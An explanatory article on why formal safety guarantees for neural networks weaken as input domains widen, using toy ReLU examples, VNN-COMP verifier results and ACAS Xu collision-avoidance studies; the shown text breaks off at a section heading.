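# How formal safety guarantees weaken as a model's input domain widens

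## What does a formal guarantee promise, and over which inputs?

A formal guarantee is a mathematically derived statement that, under listed assumptions, a system has a given property over a given set of inputs, either always or with a bounded probability of failure. Safety engineers want such guarantees because testing only samples a system's behavior. How much a guarantee can cover depends heavily on the system's inputs. One neural network, a candidate component for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, takes five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. An engineer can specify the range of each number, so every possible input is a point in a five-dimensional box. An AI assistant that accepts any text has no comparable box. A user may paste in a contract or ask for medical advice, and nobody has a formula that separates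 acceptable replies from unacceptable ones for everything a user might type.

A guarantee's input domain is the set of inputs over which it is meant to hold. The input domains of image classifiers and self-driving cars fall between the box and the open text, and the guarantees available for them differ in kind as well as strength.

### The four parts of a guarantee

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a formal guarantee for a network f: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. P defines the input domain, and Q is the specification, a precise statement of the property the system must have. The assumptions behind the derivation and the degree of certainty it provides are also part of the guarantee, but they tend to be less prominent.

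A toy network from *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verification method of that name, shows all four. The network has one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. The specification is "the output equals the input", and the input domain is all x from 0 to 1. For any such x, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. This proof covers infinitely many inputs with certainty, but it assumes that the machine does exact arithmetic and that the deployed weights match the ones on paper.

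On the wider domain from −1 to 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. At x = −1 the output is 1, so the specification is false. A weaker specification, "the output lies between 0 and 1", still holds.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail on a real computer, because computers round and the order of operations can therefore change the result. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the hardware and software they run on and change their behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable to these networks, because the tools analysed the mathematical network rather than the deployed one.

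Guarantees for systems that act on their surroundings need many more assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose guarantees relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. They require this model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, which is a demanding condition. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from the tradition that certifies aircraft software, regard such proposals as speculative.

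Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it breaks the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a system. A bound derived from samples has two numbers that are easy to confuse. In "at most one failure in a thousand inputs, with 95% confidence", the first number limits the failure rate, and the 95% means that the sampling procedure will produce a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty.

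### Sound, complete, local, global

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given system meets a specification for every input in a domain. It may return "true", "false" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "true" when the system violates the specification. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

The toy network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. One fast method tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second stays at 0, so the method correctly proves that the output lies between 0 and 1. For x from −1 to 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method puts the output between 0 and 2. It ignores the fact that the two units cannot both be large at once, so it cannot prove that the output still lies between 0 and 1. *Branch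 and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting reports of non-existent violations false alarms. The standard remedy is to split the problem and check the pieces separately. One split at x = 0 is enough here, but a large network may need very many.

Verification would be easier without soundness, but it would no longer provide a guarantee. A program could search for bad inputs and report success whenever it found none. As Szász and colleagues point out, such a program would approve every safe network, but it would also approve any unsafe network whose bad inputs it missed. An implementation may also be unsound even when its method is proved sound. *Reluplex* proves its method sound and complete but acknowledges that its implementation, which rounds numbers for speed, does not guarantee soundness.

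A local property covers only inputs close to one given input, while a global property covers every input the system may receive. The most studied local property is local robustness, which requires every input x within a small distance ε of a fixed input x₀ to receive the same label as x₀. In the global version that Fukuda and colleagues use, any two inputs x and x′ in the domain that lie within ε of each other must produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Both inputs now vary, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. In a classifier, two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant that exempts inputs near the boundary for this reason. Many specifications for controllers fall between local and global, since they cover a sizeable region but not the whole domain.

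Work on images tends to focus on local properties, partly because the true input domain is hard to define. The pictures a camera will deliver are a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, that part usually has no precise mathematical description. Researchers commonly work around this by treating the union of small regions around each training example as the domain. A proof over that union does not cover a new photograph that falls outside it.

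Robustness also concerns stability, which is different from correctness. Moving the toy network's input by ε never moves its output by more than ε, anywhere on the number line. But if its job is to copy its input, it is wrong for every negative number. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about classifiers. If a model is confidently wrong at some input, a robustness certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate of at least a stated size. That figure depends on human labels and the choice of test set. Bloomfield and Rushby say that what they really care about is assurance of accurate perception, not robustness. Engineers can write part of what "correct" means into the specification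 for a controller that reads distances and angles, but nobody can do that for whether an image shows a pedestrian.

### Four sources of assurance

The most direct source of a formal guarantee is a proof over a specified region of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts such a proof, which covers every input in the region, with a test, which checks one input.

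A certified radius is a distance from a given input within which the model's prediction provably cannot change. Brau and colleagues compute it, up to a constant factor, by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by a bound on how fast the scores can change. Some other methods give only a probabilistic guarantee for the radius.

Statistical bounds on a failure rate come from samples. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026). This calculation assumes that the analyst knows exactly how inputs will be distributed in use.

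Runtime assurance leaves the model unverified and adds a trusted monitor that overrides the model when a safety condition is about to fail. The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its components as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Any proof then concerns the monitor and the safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such overrides as a complement to proof and testing, arguing that no design-time evidence can ensure that a system will encounter only the behaviours its designers anticipated.

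### How an input domain can widen

Transport engineers describe a system's operational design domain in words, as a written list of the conditions for which they have designed the system and approved its use. For a car, the list may include weather, time of day and certain road features, according to the definition from the engineering body SAE used in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for automated driving, distinguishes this list from the conditions the vehicle will face, which are often broader. According to the standard, no practical list will cover everything, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its domain. The standard defines the domain of a car that can drive anywhere as unlimited.

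EASA, the European aviation safety agency, asks for a description of the whole system's operating conditions and a more detailed one for its machine-learning component, because the system-level description lacks the detail needed to choose training data. Even in the more detailed description, a phrase like "light rain on a motorway" does not specify a set of pixel arrays for a camera-based system, so a proof about pixels and an approval written in words may cover different situations.

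A domain can widen along several lines, and real systems usually move along more than one at a time:

- The region grows. The inputs are the same variables with looser limits, as when x ran from −1 instead of 0.
- The input gains dimensions. The aircraft network reads five numbers, while a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a one-line robustness property for images of about that size fills a couple of thousand lines in the standard format for verifiers.
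- The system handles more classes or more tasks. With ten classes, a stable label means that nine rivals stay behind; with a thousand, it means 999. With open-ended tasks, Bloomfield and Rushby observe, a hazard analysis has to consider every function that someone might ask of the system.
- The system runs for longer in a closed loop, where its outputs change its surroundings and so its later inputs. A controller with five possible actions has nearly ten million possible action sequences over ten steps.
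- The environment is open, with no complete list of what can happen, and it may react. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record built up beforehand.

### How a guarantee can weaken

"Weaker" covers several different losses, and a developer can often choose which one to accept.

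| Form of weakening | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inputs covered | The proof reaches only part of the domain | A verifier settles everything except a leftover region |
| Weaker property | The specification demands less | "The output lies between 0 and 1" replaces "the output equals the input" |
| Lower confidence | "Never" becomes "rarely, and probably" | 3,000 trials without failure support a rate of at most one in a thousand, at 95% confidence |
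| More assumptions | The claim stays the same but depends on more | A test result holds only if use resembles the tests |
| Higher cost | The same claim takes more computation, perhaps more than anyone can afford | A complete verifier runs out of time |
| Outright falsity | The wider domain contains a counterexample | The toy network at x = −1 |

A developer ends up without a proof whether a property is false or just takes too much computation to verify, so the two cases can look alike from outside. In the second case, the property may still be true, and a better verifier or a bigger computer might prove it. This second case is common. Complete verification of the most common networks and properties is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than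 a few million neurons as a challenge in practice, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard properties often remain out of reach with a reasonable amount of computation. If the property is false, no verifier will help, and the developer has to change the system, the specification or the domain.

Whether a guarantee is lost suddenly or gradually can depend on the kind of guarantee. Suppose the toy network's domain runs from −a to 1. The claim that the output equals the input for every input is a theorem at a = 0, but it is false for any a above 0, however small. If the guarantee is instead statistical and inputs are spread evenly across the domain, the claim fails for about 1% of inputs at a = 0.01, and that share rises smoothly as a grows. A looser specification, that the output stays within 2a of the input, remains provable for every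 a, but it becomes less useful as a grows.

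## Why does proving a property for every input get harder as the input set grows?

Testing every input is rarely possible, even in a small region. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If every value may move by one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² images to test, a number with 1,466 digits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the network and look at its outputs needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs.

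A neural network is a known formula, so a verifier can use its weights to work out what it does to a whole set of inputs at once, rather than testing them one by one. The number of inputs in the set then matters much less, just as a proof by induction covers every whole number in two steps. The difficulty comes from the number of different ways the network can behave within the set, which usually grows as the set widens.

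### Bounds that are sound but too wide

The hidden units in the toy network of the previous section are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is off when its input z is negative, and its output is then 0. It is on when z is positive, and its output is then z itself. Consider a network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The network returns 0 when x is negative, x itself when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is larger, so it meets the specification "the output lies between 0 and 1" for every number x. The verifier has to derive this from the weights.

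The simplest method pushes an interval through the layers one at a time, as with the toy network. On the narrow input domain from 0.4 to 0.6, the first unit ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The second receives values from −0.6 to −0.4, so it stays at 0. The computed output range is 0.4 to 0.6, which matches the true range exactly.

On the domain from 0 to 3, the first unit ranges from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The method therefore reports an output between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. The true range is still 0 to 1. These bounds are sound but too wide to prove the specification. As in the toy network, the method ignores the link between the two units. An output of −2 would require x to be 0 in the first unit and 3 in the second.

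Splitting the domain at x = 1 makes the bounds exact from 0 to 1, where the second unit is off. From 1 to 3 both units are on, and plain intervals still give −1 to 3. A verifier that keeps the terms symbolic can subtract x − 1 from x and get 1, so the two parts together give exactly 0 to 1.

A verifier that used only plain intervals would have to keep splitting the input range into smaller pieces. For a piece of width w lying between 1 and 3, it computes an output between 1 − w and 1 + w. It needs 20 pieces to prove that the output never exceeds 1.1, and no finite number of pieces will prove that the output never exceeds 1. Specifications that the network only just satisfies therefore take a lot of computation to verify.

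Modern tools carry straight-line bounds through the network, which preserve some of the connection to x. On the domain from 0 to 3, the second unit receives z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 2. Its graph is a bent line. A straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies above it, at a height of 2x/3, so f(x) is at least x − 2x/3, which is never negative. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line, but the choice of slope affects how tight the bound on f(x) is. Setting α = 0 gives only f(x) ≤ x, which allows outputs up to 3. Setting α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which makes the bounds exact without any cutting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how one leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes its bounds automatically by gradient ascent.

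Suppose the domain now runs from −1 to 3. The true output range stays the same, since every added input gives 0. But the first unit can now be off as well as on, so the verifier has to put straight lines around two bent graphs instead of one. Even with the best choice of slopes, it can only show that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This interval is twice as wide as the true range, whereas the bounds were exact before the domain grew by a third.

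A ReLU is undecided ("unstable" in the technical literature) when the verifier's bounds on its input include both negative and positive values. A decided unit acts as a linear function, so it adds no error to straight-line bounds. Widening the input domain of a fixed network can make decided units undecided, but never the reverse. In a deep network the error also accumulates, because loose bounds on one layer leave more units undecided in the next.

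### Branch and bound

One cut repairs the last example. For x below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. For x from 0 to 3, the straight-line bounds already gave 0 to 1. Verifiers automate this as a loop called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, mark the region as proved. If some trial input in the region violates it, stop and report a counterexample.
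3. Otherwise cut the region in two, add both parts to the list of open regions, and go back to step 1 with the next one.

The property is proved once no open regions remain.

A verifier can split each input's range into pieces and check each resulting box separately. Ten pieces per input gives 100,000 boxes for a model with five inputs, which a single graphics card can check, but 10³⁰⁷² boxes for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Real tools split only where the bounds on the model's output are loose, so they need far fewer boxes than a regular grid. But narrowing the range of one brightness value in the image leaves the other 3,071 ranges as wide as before, so the bounds barely improve.

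The verifier can instead cut on the units, picking an undecided ReLU and treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case that unit becomes linear, however many pixels the input has. PyRAT, a French verifier described in Kaulen and colleagues' report, cuts inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. Cutting on k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. The aircraft networks of the previous section have 300 hidden units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verifiers usually finish because good bounds close most branches early. When the bounds fail to do this, each further undecided unit can double the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time. Under a fixed time limit, a small widening of the domain is then enough to change the answer from "proved" to "unknown".

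Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of on and off units can occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A thousand lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions, so a network with a thousand such units has at most that many combinations, rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A network with few inputs can therefore be very large and still be manageable to verify.

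SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes straight-line bounds without splitting, so its results show how much splitting contributes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report them beside those of full verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. On the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while five tools with more elaborate methods proved all 139. On a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, it proved 120 of 121. A problem with thousands of inputs can therefore need almost no splitting if the bounds stay tight over the region being checked.

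### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

*Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input meets one list of linear conditions while its output meets another, such as "the input is in the box and the output is unsafe". A proposed input is easy to check by running the network. Finding such an input, or showing that none exists, is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

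The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the goal is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up such units gives the number of failed clauses. Setting every input to 0.5 would also make this sum zero, so the network computes a second sum that adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This term is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that proves "no input makes both sums zero" has therefore proved that the puzzle has no solution.

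A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle and on thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Shrinking the input region does not remove the worst case, because a network with larger weights can encode the same puzzle in a region of any size.

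The theorem is about the worst case, however, and people do not train networks to encode hard puzzles. Even deliberate encodings are not always hard. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. The theorem also does not rule out fast, incomplete verifiers or make any property unprovable. For a ReLU network and a bounded region, a complete verifier will always finish eventually, which is not true of the undecidable questions that arise for some richer systems.

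The theorem gives no estimate of how long a particular trained network will take, and for that one has to look at experiments.

### What verifiers managed in 2025 and 2026

The best public record comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Kaulen and colleagues organised the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits in each benchmark added up to at most six hours. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it lost 150 for a wrong answer. Teams had to lock their settings before the final test sets became public.

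Ladner and colleagues ran a larger edition in July 2026, with 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won both editions. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and incurred no penalties for wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it over two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks, ordered by input count. The counts of proved, refuted and open instances are for 2025. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, so a score of 100% does not mean the networks are safe.

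| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Small images | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 | 85% | 84% |
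| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% | 80% |
| Indoor camera images | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

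α,β-CROWN solved every instance for networks with up to 67 million parameters and for one with 138 million. But it left more than a third of the instances unsolved for much smaller vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters, even though the properties tested on them allow each brightness value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

The networks themselves are part of the explanation. The lattice networks have only two inputs, many of their 67 million weights are zero, and their special structure is known to allow fast verification. Vision transformers contain attention layers, which multiply varying quantities together, and splitting into on/off cases does not make such a product linear. The team that proposed the benchmark had already cut its transformers down to two or three layers to make verification more feasible.

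The rest comes from how people chose the instances. The VGGNet-16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the input count in the table overstates how much varies in some of them. The 18 VGGNet-16 instances shared six hours in 2026, an average of 20 minutes each, while the transformer instances get 100 seconds each. For the transformers, the proposers also discarded every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a basic bounding method could certify easily. The 62.5% is therefore a success rate on cases of intermediate difficulty rather than on all test images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks went through similar filters, though their proposers kept some instances with counterexamples.

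Competing teams propose benchmarks and vote on which ones count for the main ranking. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25. The results can still be correct, but they measure how well tools do on problems that the field finds interesting and roughly within reach, rather than on a random sample from networks in use.

The scores also include some claimed proofs that are false or can't be checked. In 2025 a tool called NNV, which includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. When the organisers rescored the results with a tiny allowance for rounding errors in counterexamples, they penalised 19 of these claims. Another 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, and one tool claimed to have proved 12 of them and another claimed 18. In 2026 ACT claimed proofs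 for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The competition had little means of catching false claims on these instances because the proposers had removed those with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the transformers have become easy to verify.

Results improved between the two editions on some problems. α,β-CROWN's rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.5% to 80%, which is more than a different draw of images would explain. Its rate on the transformers did not change. Checking the aircraft properties once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. These checks now fit within a limit of 116 seconds.

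### Parameters, inputs or region size?

Of these three measures, parameter count is the worst guide to whether verification will fail. The lattice networks show that a large network can be easy to verify. A small network can also be hard. In a flight controller for a small drone, the network to be verified has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but in 2026 PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the 68 stability properties that α,β-CROWN proved for it.

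ReluSplitter, a program designed to make benchmarks harder, provides something close to a controlled experiment. It rewrites a network so that decided units become undecided, without changing the function it computes. For example, suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) has the same value but contains two undecided units. The inputs, the region and the property stay the same, but verification gets harder. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, and PyRAT solved 35%. By 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all of that year's version. The rewriting changes the number of undecided units, which none of the three simple measures captures directly.

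The number of inputs is a better rough predictor. Nine of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 used only networks with 100 inputs or fewer, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance in them. It fully solved seven of the other 16. The pattern almost held in 2026, but α,β-CROWN left one instance unsolved in a benchmark of image generators that take five numbers as input. Those generators have up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier only has to consider the five numbers because the images are internal to the network being verified.

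Verifiers can sometimes prove even a global property when a network has few inputs. One benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a controller holds everywhere in a bounded space of two to six state variables. The certificate holds in six of the 12 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved all six in both years. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved none. These networks have only a few thousand parameters, so the result may not apply to large controllers.

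Region size is hard to compare across benchmarks because the units differ. The indoor camera benchmark covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and no formula converts that into a change in a photograph's brightness or an aircraft's speed. For one fixed network, though, region size is the most informative of the three, because the other two do not change, and enlarging the region can add undecided units and counterexamples but never remove them.

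Training can make one network easier to verify over a large input set than another is over a smaller one. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every brightness value, and checked over that range, it ran out of time on 6.6% of the images. For a network of the same design trained and checked at 8/255, it ran out of time on only 1.3%. With wider versions of the two networks, the first figure rose to 14.3% and the second stayed the same, so network size matters in some cases.

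Accuracy and the share of images certified were both lower for the wider region. The network trained for 2/255 classified 84% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 66%. For 8/255 the figures were 57% and 35%. Excluding timeouts, about 11% of images in the first case and 20% in the second were classified correctly but had a counterexample within the region. A faster verifier could certify at most an additional few per cent, the images that timed out, because the rest either have counterexamples or are misclassified even when unaltered.

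## What happened when aircraft collision-avoidance networks were checked under wider conditions?

The aircraft problems that the best verifiers now solve fully concern a network's output at a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on dozens of consecutive outputs, across a wide range of speeds and positions. Several teams have also tried to prove that the aircraft stay apart, using the same or closely related networks under different conditions, so their results are close to a controlled test of widening the input domain.

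### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers computed a score for each possible advisory at each point on a grid of encounters, and stored the scores in lookup tables. The tables take up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables in about three megabytes.

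Each network takes five numbers as input. The system chooses which network to run based on two other quantities, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine possible values), which gives 45 combinations. Once a second, the chosen network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

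These networks imitate an early prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer built two related notional systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, because parts of the real family of systems were not public (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). None of these networks is in service, so a collision found in one is not evidence of a fault in a deployed system.

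### What the single-step proofs left out

*Reluplex* introduced ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and *UR4NNV* (2024) describes several in plain words. One requires the network to advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and another requires it to advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Ladner and colleagues check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives their 186 instances.

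Checking single-step properties is open-loop verification, which examines the network alone. Closed-loop verification also includes how the aircraft move in response. Julian and Kochenderfer call the single-step properties sanity checks. An advisory to turn right can be sensible at every moment and still come too late to prevent a collision, and a good advisory does not help if the network reverses it a second later.

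### Proofs at fixed speeds

All these studies count an encounter as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally while too close in altitude. To look for collisions, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the networks might issue in each cell. They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until they found no new cells. If none of the reachable cells contains a collision, the system is safe for all time.

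In the HorizontalCAS analysis, the protected aircraft flew at a fixed speed of 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. When both aircraft turned at exactly the assumed rates, the proof succeeded and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. It required 14.8 billion queries to the verifier and 227 hours of processor time.

They then relaxed the conditions one by one, and the proof failed each time:

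- A slight uncertainty in the turn rates was enough to lose it. New networks, trained to issue alerts more readily, tolerated an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees per second.
- An error of up to 5% in the intruder's measured position made the verifier's work take about a hundred times longer, and the proof still failed. In many cells, the networks could issue both a strong left and a strong right turn.
- Giving both aircraft the same speed also defeated the method.

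These failures do not show that HorizontalCAS is unsafe, because the cells include some motions that could never happen.

Clavière and colleagues analysed the prototype ACAS Xu networks themselves, again at fixed speeds (700 feet per second for the drone and 600 for the intruder). Both aircraft flew at the same altitude and started 8,000 feet apart. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only around 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The remaining cases were undecided.

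### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, let the drone's speed vary from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200, the full ranges used in training. The encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range.

The other assumptions favour the system. Its sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Sensor noise, a slow pilot or a hostile intruder therefore cannot be the cause of a collision under these conditions.

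Their method also simplifies the controller. It rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network, so a finite number of network runs covers every case. It then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
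3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no states remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Starting from collisions keeps the search small because they occupy only a circle 500 feet in radius around one aircraft. The method doesn't analyze a network's internal workings, so the network's size hardly matters, but it is practical only for networks with few inputs.

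The search found collisions, usually in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one case, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps advising right turns for nearly a minute. The drone turns about 100 degrees, but the aircraft still come within about 300 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range might fix this case.

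The system causes another collision by turning the drone back into the path of a fast intruder approaching from behind. The drone was already moving clear of that path. Given the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried narrowing the drone's speed range:

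| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 185 | Proved safe with rounding, in 61 seconds |
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions in the original networks |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Proved safe with rounding, in about 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Collision in the original networks at a drone speed of 964 |
| 100 to 1,200 | Below 400 | Collision in the original networks at an intruder speed of 390 |

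The two proofs apply to a system that rounds its inputs and do not carry over to the original networks, although the collisions do occur with those networks. The proofs also check for collisions only once a second. An engineer could build the rounding into the real controller, which would then behave like a large lookup table.

Almost all of the speed range covered by the 32-minute proof, which checked 3.7 million cases, is also above what the ACAS Xu standard requires. The range starts at 1,000 feet per second, or about 590 knots, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

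Random simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft converging in altitude, only about one collision occurred per 14 batches. None of those collisions involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

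### From a safe rule to a property of the network

Forward and backward searches follow an encounter step by step. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid this with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope (a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state) and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever.

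Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is closing on the car ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing. The envelope permits any acceleration that will still leave enough room to brake at the next decision. If the gap is 41 metres and the controller decides every tenth of a second, coasting would shrink the gap to 39 metres, so the envelope forbids coasting but permits full braking. A controller that follows this rule at each decision will have enough room again at the next one, so the argument holds for a trip of any length.

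The network then has to meet one specification: in every state with enough room to brake, it must output an action that the envelope permits. Like the ten sanity checks, this specification covers a single step, but it was chosen so that it implies the closed-loop guarantee.

These specifications contain squares and products, which ordinary verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with linear pieces, pass the result to an existing verifier, and check any apparent counterexamples against the exact formula. On a cruise-control network, this method took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time over the whole input range they studied. Of four established closed-loop tools, only one proved any safety result, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second across 0.009% of the states.

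### Vertical advisories

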